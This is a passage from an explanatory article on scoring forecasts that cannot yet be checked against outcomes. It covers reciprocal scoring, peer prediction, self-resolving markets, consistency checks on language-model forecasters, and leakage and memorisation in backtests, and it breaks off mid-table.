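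| One probability for a fixed horizon, and observation ends unpredictably | Censoring-weighted Brier score, with the same weights for every forecast | False forecasts can win if some kinds of case have shorter observation, and a few cases may dominate |
| A yes can come early, but a no only at the deadline | Average over the full scheduled time, with zeros after an early yes | Good early forecasts earn small scores, which may put people off |
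| Late results are worth less to the organiser | A weight that depends on the deadline and is fixed in advance | People may neglect the questions with low weights |
| The evidence leans one way but does not settle the question | A fractional outcome from a judge with no stake | Forecasters predict the judge's habits |
| The premise failed, or the evidence was lost for an unrelated reason | Annulment | If the reason is related to the answer, the best report moves away from the true probability |
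| Evidence tends to disappear when the event happens | A second source named in advance, or a fraction if there is none | The judge may misjudge how many of the missing cases were yes |

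## Scoring predictions with no outcome to check

Even a fractional outcome needs evidence about what happened, and some questions will never have any. Suppose a government wants to know in August 2020 how many deaths a national mask mandate would prevent by the end of the year. The answer is the difference between the number of deaths with the mandate and the number without it, and the government will only ever see one of those numbers.

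Several methods score forecasts without waiting for an outcome. Most measure how closely a forecast agrees with other people's forecasts, while consistency checks measure how well a forecaster's own answers fit together. None measures accuracy directly, and each needs some further assumption to link a good score to the truth.

Organisers could instead ask forecasters to predict deaths with a mask mandate and deaths without one, then annul whichever question doesn't apply. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that this fails because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Suppose a mandate always prevents 30,000 deaths. Without a mandate, a severe epidemic would kill 400,000 people and a mild one 200,000. Governments impose a mandate in 80% of severe epidemics and 20% of mild ones. If severe and mild epidemics are equally likely,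 the correct forecasts are 330,000 deaths with a mandate and 240,000 without, so the mandate appears to cause 90,000 extra deaths.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers split people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. They pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

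Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on more than one answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people win a prize only if they give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, 500 million is the only equilibrium left, assuming that everyone who does the modelling reaches the same number.

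Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that did have outcomes. In June 2021 they randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups and asked them for ten forecasts about the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. Each group had five prizes. The table gives squared errors, where lower is better, scaled so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

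| Group | People | What won a prize | Median error of the central forecasts | Median error of the full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | A lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

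Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the full ranges. It may still be moderately worse on the central forecasts. Each group had a standard error of 0.05, so the true gap could be around 0.14 in either direction, compared with the 0.19 by which ordinary scoring beat the lottery.

The bigger limitation is that this group was predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who were themselves competing on real outcomes, rather than the forecasts of its peers. Nobody can pay a panel based on outcomes when a question never resolves.

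The second study had no such anchor. In August 2020 two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the 2020 figure. They expected a mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths that year, and masks combined with a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent over 40,000. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

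Later studies of real policies supported part of the ranking, finding that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and the later evidence for such orders was weak. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be partly because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

The main objection is that the method rewards shared errors. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use to justify it, each forecaster's error is independent, so the errors tend to cancel out. But real forecasters read the same news and epidemiological models. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was about 379,000. If both teams' medians were close to 280,000, someone who forecast exactly 379,000 would have earned less than someone who repeated the common mistake. A larger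 prize might make people work harder, but they would also give up more money by disagreeing with the other forecasters.

### Peer prediction

Paying people for agreement can also discourage honest reports on simple checks. Suppose two moderators each judge whether a social media post is false. One post in ten is false, and each moderator judges correctly 80% of the time. A moderator who thinks a post is false should expect a colleague to agree only 38% of the time, because most posts are true. If the site pays for matching verdicts, the moderator can expect to earn more by reporting that the post is true.

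*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, treats each verdict as a forecast of the colleague's verdict. Here, "false" means a 38% chance that the colleague says "false", and "fine" means a 22% chance that the colleague says "false". The site pays the log score of that forecast. Since the log score is proper, a moderator who believes the chance is 38% expects the highest payment from saying "false". The site has to know the share of false posts and the moderators' accuracy to calculate these percentages.

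Honest reporting is an equilibrium under this scheme, but so is always saying "fine" without reading anything. If both moderators do that, each scores ln 0.78 = −0.24 on every post, while honest moderators average −0.56. One remedy is to use many posts and score the moderators on how often their answers match on the same post, minus how often they match when each is judging a different post. Moderators who always say "fine" match equally often in both cases, so they score zero.

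### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know anything in advance. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the person's own prediction. The first term, the *information score*, is high if an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, the *prediction score*, is highest for someone who predicts the shares exactly. The organiser chooses the weight α, which is 1 in the example below.

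Suppose 1,000 researchers say whether they believe a published claim that nobody will ever test. The 400 who say yes predict that 50% will say yes, and the 600 who say no predict 20%.

| Answer | Share giving it | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 29% | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| No | 60% | 66% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

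The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who believes the claim expects 50% to agree and knows that doubters will predict fewer. If 50% do agree, "yes" gets an information score of 0.46 and "no" gets −0.24. A doubter expects only 20% to agree, and at that share "no" gets 0.09 and "yes" gets −0.18. Each side therefore expects to score best by answering honestly. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large survey if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and updates them rationally.

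The people who said yes won because their answer was more common than predicted, which doesn't make the claim true. The serum tests honesty, so if the whole field is sincerely wrong, it will reward wrong answers. Karger and colleagues cite some evidence that it works, a 2017 study in which it made people more honest in online surveys.

Empty answers are a problem here too. If the survey limits predictions to 99%, and everyone says yes and predicts 99% yes, each person gets 0.01 for information and −0.01 for prediction, a total of zero. The only person to say no would get about ln(0.001/0.01) = −2.3, so nobody has a reason to answer differently. Honest answers in the example also average zero, because at α = 1 the winners' gains equal the losers' losses. At α = 0.5, honest answers average 0.035 and empty ones 0.005, so the group scores higher by answering honestly.

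### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays people according to its own final forecast. It works as follows:

1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k people get a flat fee.
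4. Everyone else is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one.

If a person moves the forecast from q′ to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r · ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

Moving it from 50% to 60% earns 0.06 if the final forecast is 70% and loses 0.02 if it is 50%.

People could try to influence the final forecaster, who can see what they said. They would have a reason to exaggerate, because two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones. The gap of at least k people reduces this incentive, because each later person adds information that makes any one report less influential.

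The main theorem says that if k is large enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report their true beliefs and to believe that others do the same. It rests on five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and cares only about average winnings, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same prior beliefs.
- Different private information leads to different probabilities, so people can work out from a forecast what its author knew.
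- Once the true answer is fixed, each person's private information is independent of everyone else's.
- Nobody's information is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues also give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough to bring a person's expectation of the final forecast close to their own honest probability. If everyone has a private hint that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to bring the two within one percentage point. If the hints are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

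This design deals better with uninformative answers. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and the payments are zero, whereas people who answer honestly would expect to earn more. There is another equilibrium in which everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible.

The independence assumption is the hardest to defend. If 50 people have read the same mistaken article, the later ones add little new information, and the final forecast will probably contain the mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues have proved their result but have not tested the market with real people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

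### Scoring against a later crowd

Many unresolved questions already have a crowd forecast on a site such as Metaculus. The original design of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used these forecasts for scoring. While a market question was open, a system's score was the squared difference between its forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the question resolved, the score was calculated from the outcome instead.

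The interim score measures agreement with the crowd, and it can stand in for accuracy if the crowd is right on average. Let p be the system's forecast, c the crowd's and o the outcome. If the event really has probability c, the expected Brier score is

E[(p − o)²] = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last part doesn't depend on p, so the interim score ranks systems in the same order as the expected Brier score. If the crowd forecast is 30%, then on both measures a system that predicted 20% scores 0.08 better than one that predicted 60%. As with fractional outcomes, a system that matches the crowd gets a perfect 0 until the question resolves, so a fair comparison should use the same questions at the same stage.

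If the crowd is wrong, ranking systems by how closely they match its forecast can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the crowd's forecast is 30%. A system that predicts 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, against 0.33 for one that copies the crowd (lower is better). But the interim score, measured against the crowd's forecast, is 0.09 for the first system and 0 for the copier, so the copier ranks higher.

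Later crowds seem to be better informed. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data (Dominus, 2026), market prices on 3,175 resolved questions had a Brier score of 0.077 on the day the forecasts were due and 0.084 ten days earlier.

The same analysis shows how much credit a system may get for copying the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the ten-day-old price along with each question. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest were the superforecasters' median and a system from the company Cassi AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the Cassi system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, though the superforecasters'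 answers date from 2024. Both findings can be true because an entry can match excellent human forecasters while adding little to a price that both could see.

Crowd comparisons can also help find good forecasters early. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck, which can mean months of waiting for outcomes. But a test that compares forecasters with the crowd is most likely to reject people who see things the crowd misses.

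### Chains of short forecasts

For a question about 2050, organisers could score each year's forecast against the next year's, and the last one against the outcome. Everyone but the last group would be paid within a year. Srinivasan and colleagues consider a similar option for their market, in which each person's payment depends on the forecast of someone a fixed number of places later. This pays people sooner but removes the limit on the organiser's possible losses.

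Such a chain measures how well people predict changes of opinion. It also measures accuracy if each group expects the next to be honest and better informed. In that case, the best forecast of next year's probability is today's, because anyone who expected it to rise should already have raised their own. If every group expects the next to repeat the same mistake, the mistake can last until 2050.

Some forecasting mistakes show up before the outcome is known. If forecasts on many questions keep drifting in a direction that people could have predicted, the forecasters should have updated sooner. The size of the changes can also reveal mistakes. For honest, rational forecasts that start at p, the squared changes up to the outcome add up to p(1 − p) on average. Forecasts that start at 36% in 2024, on questions that resolve in 2050, should therefore change by about 9 or 10 percentage points in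 a typical year if news arrives evenly. Much smaller changes would mean that most of the news comes late or that the forecasters are ignoring it.

### Consistency checks

Probabilities of related events limit one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday, 50% on Sunday and 5% on both days. The first two add up to 110%, so the chance of rain on both days must be at least 10%, and 5% is too low. The chance of rain on both days also can't be more than 50%, because it can't exceed the chance of rain on Sunday.

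Someone could make a guaranteed profit from this mistake. They sell the forecaster a Saturday contract for 60 cents and a Sunday contract for 50 cents, each paying $1 if it rains that day. They also buy a contract from the forecaster for 5 cents that pays $1 if it rains on both days. This leaves them with $1.05. If it rains on one day, they owe $1. If it rains on both, they owe $2 and receive $1. They make at least 5 cents whatever the weather.

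*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses this idea to score AI systems. The researchers wrote sets of related questions, asked eight language models each question separately, and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. They used ten kinds of check, such as the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). All the questions had resolved by the time of the study, so the researchers could also check whether the inconsistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

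| Measured for each forecaster | Correlation with Brier score, questions from Metaculus and Manifold | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" check, as in the rain example | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation check: P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

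Inconsistency predicted accuracy, but the ten checks together did only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. Much of the correlation may exist because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. The conditional check did much better than the exam, though it was the best of ten on one set of questions, and the study covered few forecasters. Another measure of inconsistency gave higher overall correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66.

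A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check and the "A and B" check, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may be part of why the conditional check is more informative. The researchers also built a system that adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent with each other. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks the system used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

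Inconsistency is therefore stronger evidence against a forecaster than consistency is in their favour. Even o1-mini, a model designed to reason at length, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. At least one of the two probabilities in each of those pairs must be wrong, and this can be known before the questions resolve. The researchers have also published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve in 2028, when it will be possible to test whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate over several years.

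## Testing and training on past cases with known outcomes

A *backtest* uses questions that have already resolved, so the tester does not have to wait for the outcome. The tester withholds the outcome from the system, asks what probability the system would have given on some earlier date, and can score the answer at once. Because a backtest can supply thousands of scored answers in a short time, researchers also use it to train models.

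### How a backtest works

Suppose it is 1 October 2026 and a model's training text ends on 1 January 2026.

1. Choose a cutoff, the date on which the model is supposed to be answering. It should fall after the training text ends, say on 1 March 2026.
2. Freeze the sources. Save documents as they stood on the cutoff date, and let the model read nothing else.
3. Write questions that somebody could have asked on that date, using only the frozen sources.
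4. Resolve them with later sources that the model never sees.
5. If some of the questions are for training, split them by date, so that the model trains on earlier questions and faces later ones in the test.

Such a test can only cover delays up to the time between the end of the training text and today, which is nine months here. Paleka and colleagues show that this window is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after the training text ends and replace them faster. A current model can't be cleanly backtested on most of the slow tasks described earlier, such as predicting whether a trial will confirm a cancer drug's benefit.

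An older model has a longer window but is a worse forecaster. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a short window ties the training to the conditions of one period, so a model trained on events from an economic boom may do badly in a recession. They suggest also using older events that models remember poorly, such as which of two things did better, and invented events whose outcomes no model could remember.

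### Future-as-Label

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used backtests to extend RLVR, the training method that rewards answers a program can check, to forecasting. They froze a collection of English-language news articles at a series of dates and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes from later news. They trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested on 500 with forecast dates from February 2025. A second test used 293 questions written by people for Metaculus.

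The model trained was Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each question, it wrote four chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and the reward was the log score. Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −0.92, which average −0.47. Training makes the reasoning behind the first two forecasts more likely, because they scored above the average, and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. On a single question, this favors the boldest forecast that turned out right. Over thousands of questions, the model does best by giving honest probabilities, because the log score is proper.

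| Model | Brier score, 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error, same questions | Brier score, 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 |

Lower is better in every column. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen.

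The gain of 0.068 on the Metaculus questions is large, but the starting point was poor, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Much of the gain probably came from better calibration. If the calibration gap was about the same on every question, it added roughly 0.22², or 0.047, to the Brier score before training and 0.011 afterwards, which would account for about half of the improvement. The rest would come from better distinguishing events that happen from events that don't.

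The questions had horizons of days to several weeks, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts over years. Turtel and colleagues also discarded every generated question that the resolver could not settle with high confidence. This may have removed the harder cases, as often happens when only resolved cases are kept. We also can't tell from the 5,620 remaining questions what share of the original ones resolved.

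The resolver's mistakes also affect training. If it gives the wrong verdict on a random 3% of questions, an event with a 99% chance of happening has a 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 96% chance of a "yes" verdict, so a model gets the best expected log score by predicting 96%. Paleka and colleagues show that with such errors, a forecaster who avoids probabilities near 0% and 100% can outscore one who reports the true probabilities.

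### Do Your Own Research

Turtel and colleagues chose the articles that their model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model do its own searching during training. They trained it on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. On each question, the model could run up to three web searches, open pages and look up economic data before giving a probability. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score.

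Searching today's web for evidence about a past question may turn up the answer, so Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result for later information. They also hid the market price, because models that could see it mostly copied it.

The trained model, a version of Qwen3.5-35B, had a Brier score of 0.254 on the test questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools. This margin of 0.002 is too small to show which model forecasts better, although Afifi and colleagues say their model beat every frontier model they tested. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, their Brier scores on a single question differ by roughly 0.1. The average difference over 265 questions then has a standard error of about 0.006, three times the margin.

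Both models also did worse than answering 50% every time. The study scored each declined question as 0.25, the same as a 50% answer, so a model that declined every question would have beaten both. The market price scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the set hard by keeping only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff. On the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, the trained model's lead over Claude grew to 0.007, but it scored 0.274, again worse than answering 50%.

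Other results are more convincing. Training cut the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%. The trained model also cost about 5% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.5, so it would be useful even if it only matched Opus.

One of the published runs shows how a strict filter can deprive a model of useful information. The question, with a cutoff of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to open, and one search returned a single article from August 2024. The model then reasoned about what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. It answered 20% and scored well because the meeting did not happen. But a forecaster in June 2026 would have had far better information, so a backtest like this may underrate a model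 that could use it.

### Predicting which research ideas will succeed

Public leaderboards, where machine-learning researchers compare methods, are an easy source of cases with known outcomes. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards on the site Papers with Code. A language model summarised each method without its results, and the model under test had to pick which idea scored higher on a given benchmark.

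Each model saw every pair of ideas in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. After training on the known winners, Qwen3-8B got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training.

But the main test did not measure foresight, because Mule and colleagues split the ideas at random within each period, so the training and test sets covered the same years. A model could learn from the training pairs which kinds of method had won by 2023 and apply that to a pair from 2020, although no idea appeared in both sets.

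A harder test used 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, outside language processing, the field on which the models had trained. The best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Guessing separately each time would score 25% under the both-orders rule. But a model that always followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the longer description, would score about 50% if that rule had nothing to do with success. The 49.1% could therefore reflect consistency without any skill. The trained models gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85% of the main test pairs. If the rate here was exactly 85%, the best version chose the better idea on about 58% of the pairs it answered consistently, which would show modest skill.

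A third test, with 1,750 pairs built by another research group, gave a better result of 67.5%. An earlier system from that group, using GPT-4.1 with a search tool, got 51.4%. The trained models seem to have learnt something about which methods work, but the evidence that they can predict the results of future research is much weaker.

### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to questions from a time traveller who already knows the outcomes. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody could know that the answer was no until 2040. They call this *logical leakage*, and the early-yes bias described earlier is its main source.

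They checked one set of past questions that had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve that early only if the answer was yes. Early resolutions like this make up at least 3.8% of this set and at least 10% of another, as noted earlier. Their rule is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now, so the Sudan question could not be used until 2036, however clear the answer already is.

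The choice of cutoffs can also leak answers. Afifi and colleagues set each cutoff 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. A question with a deadline six months after its cutoff must therefore have resolved early, almost certainly as yes. A model could learn this pattern in training unless the researchers had removed such questions.

A different problem with writing the questions afterwards is that their wording can reveal the answers. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them tend to have the answer yes. They can also be strangely specific; one was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such set of questions, without any documents. It chose the right answer out of four up to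 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it must have been using clues in the wording. Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk by writing their questions only from articles published before the cutoff.

The outcomes of past questions also share causes. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A system that treated the eventual winner as certain to win would outscore one that gave well-calibrated probabilities, and if people test enough systems, the top scorer may just have been lucky. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate test periods with different cutoffs.

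The order of training questions also matters, because a model trained on the result of an election can work out who won the primary before it. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on events from just before each question, so it practises only short-range forecasts.

### Pages with the wrong date

Many backtests have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, searching only for pages from before each question opened. They had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the question's outcome.

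| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

They found four causes:

- People update pages. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article about North Korea had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
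- Pages state the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Silence can be informative. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 did not mention a war, which all but answered whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only pages without leaked information, and improved to 0.108 when it saw the pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer. The effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller, because they chose only questions whose answers had leaked, but the improvement is larger than the entire gain from Turtel and colleagues' training.

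Clean pages did not help, since the same model scored 0.244 with no pages. The model may have used them badly, or the pages that discuss a question in useful detail may also be the ones people keep updating.

Saving pages before the questions resolve avoids most of these leaks. It also avoids a subtler one, because today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learnt since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Filtering a news archive by publication date, as Turtel and colleagues did, can still let through articles that somebody later edited without changing the date.

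### Measuring what a model remembers

A model may also have memorized the answer in training. Developers publish the date when a model's training text ends, but these dates are unreliable. OpenAI gives October 2023 for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its training text ended in November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, though it may have guessed from earlier reports. They consider it safe to test a model on events after its release date, because a released model normally does not change.

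Some of Turtel and colleagues' test questions are doubtful by that stricter rule, because their forecast dates start in February 2025, before Alibaba released Qwen3 that April. But the untrained model scored poorly, which suggests it remembered few of the outcomes.

A common check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training text ends. If it does much better on the earlier ones, people suspect it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison with five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the training text ended. None could have seen an answer, but four still did significantly better on the earlier ones, probably because their general knowledge was more up to date for those questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish up-to-date knowledge from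 remembered answers, however many questions there are.

Even a partial memory can distort a score badly. Let b be the Brier score of an honest forecast and w the share of the way that memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome. The score then improves by

b · w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event that happened, so the Brier score is b = 0.36. A memory with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that a full memory (w = 1) would give. The benefit is largest for surprising outcomes, since an honest forecast already scores well on the others.

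To measure the leakage, one needs a reference from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two:

- *The end of the training text.* Real skill should change gradually with a question's date, while remembered answers stop at a particular point. If the scores suddenly get worse there, the jump measures the leakage near that date.
- *A clean second model*, which has not seen the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its training text ends and 0.18 on later ones, while the clean model has 0.16 and 0.20. The clean model's score worsens by 0.04 without any leakage, so the other model's extra 0.02 is the estimate of leakage. Its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

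The researchers checked these methods by leaking outcomes on purpose. They trained two copies of one model on documents about 988 questions, identical except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy's Brier scores were about 0.01 better with one document per question and 0.063 better with 64 per question. The two copies did equally well on questions that had no documents.

The jump was easy to detect, but at 0.052 it was about twice the average benefit on the planted questions (0.024). The copy had learnt from its documents that most answers were no, which made its later forecasts worse. So a jump is good evidence of leakage but a poor guide to how much to correct a score. The clean-model method can supply a correction, but only if the second model's knowledge goes out of date in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, they found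 an apparent leak of 0.055, but a better-matched model showed no significant leak.

The methods found one clear sign of leakage in leading models, a jump of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which rests on only 60 questions from before the end of its training text. The other models showed no significant leakage, but most of these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more. They could easily miss a leak of 0.04, which would be 20 times the margin between the top two models in Afifi and colleagues' test.

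### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to keep outcomes out of a model's memory is to train it from scratch on text written before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In a financial forecasting test, models that had seen later text earned significantly higher returns than models that had not. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 54% of language models' apparent ability to predict share returns from news remains without leakage. The figure is a lower bound because the leak-free model was also smaller than the models it replaced, which may explain some of the loss.

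Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back much further in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly from digitised books. Later text easily gets into such collections. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", and another, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the US president in 1936. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. To teach the model to answer questions, they accepted only answers that used words from a historical source and a short list of function words. A modern model still wrote the first 1,000 questions, though people checked them.

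They then gave the model descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the text was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1913 were less probable, while the date made little difference for a modern model. Excluding later knowledge also makes a model less capable. The 1913 model got 43% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a modern model about half its size.

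Models like these could make backtests over decades possible. Someone could ask the 1913 model for the probability of an event by 1938 and score the answer today. However, the model would be a weak forecaster, and people who know the history would still choose the questions. Luo and colleagues took their events from Wikipedia's timelines, which list only things that happened, so a forecaster who always said yes would get a perfect score. A fair 25-year test would need questions from the period, such as predictions in 1913 newspapers, including the ones that turned out wrong.

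## Training a model when outcomes take longer than training

Past outcomes can train a model only where the outcome doesn't depend on the model's answer, such as whether a country held an election. Hidden defects in a program depend on the code the model writes, so a developer who wants to train a model on the defects in the code it wrote has to wait until somebody finds them. By then, the developer has probably replaced the model.

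### Two-year outcomes and five-month models

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. In June 2026 its Qwen Team published *The Verification Horizon*, which describes work with Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7. Counting Qwen3.5, that is at least three new versions in 14 months, or an average of one every five months or less.

A training run can be much shorter than the wait for outcomes. In one set of experiments with a small model, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, limited each run to four hours. All but 18 of about 60 runs finished 300 steps, or rounds of answers and rewards, in that time. If every step had to wait two years for outcomes, 300 steps would take 600 years. Large models take longer to train, but even a run of several months would end before the first two-year outcome arrived.

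The developer can keep collecting new answers while waiting for outcomes. Suppose the current model answers 1,000 new questions every month and each outcome takes two years to arrive. From the third year on, the developer receives 1,000 outcomes a month and can update the model each time. But those outcomes are for answers the model gave two years earlier, about five versions ago. The current model may no longer write such answers, so training on them may teach it little. If the outcomes don't depend on the answers, the developer can run a backtest, asking the current model the old questions and scoring its new answers, with the usual risk of leakage.

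### Learning from cases that are still open

Advertising companies have long had the same problem, with delays of days instead of years. They want to predict who will buy something after clicking an ad, but the purchase can come up to a month later. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) trains two models together, one to predict whether a purchase will ever come and one to predict how long it will take.

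Let p be the chance that a case ever turns positive and λ the rate at which the eventual positives arrive. If the delays are exponential, the chance of having heard nothing after time t is

1 − p + p · e^(−λt)

This is the mixture cure model again, with p in place of π, except that p and λ can depend on the features of each case. The last term divided by the whole gives the chance that a silent case will still turn positive. With p = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 a year, an average delay of two years:

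| Time without news | Chance of hearing nothing for that long | Chance that a silent case still turns positive |
|---|---|---|
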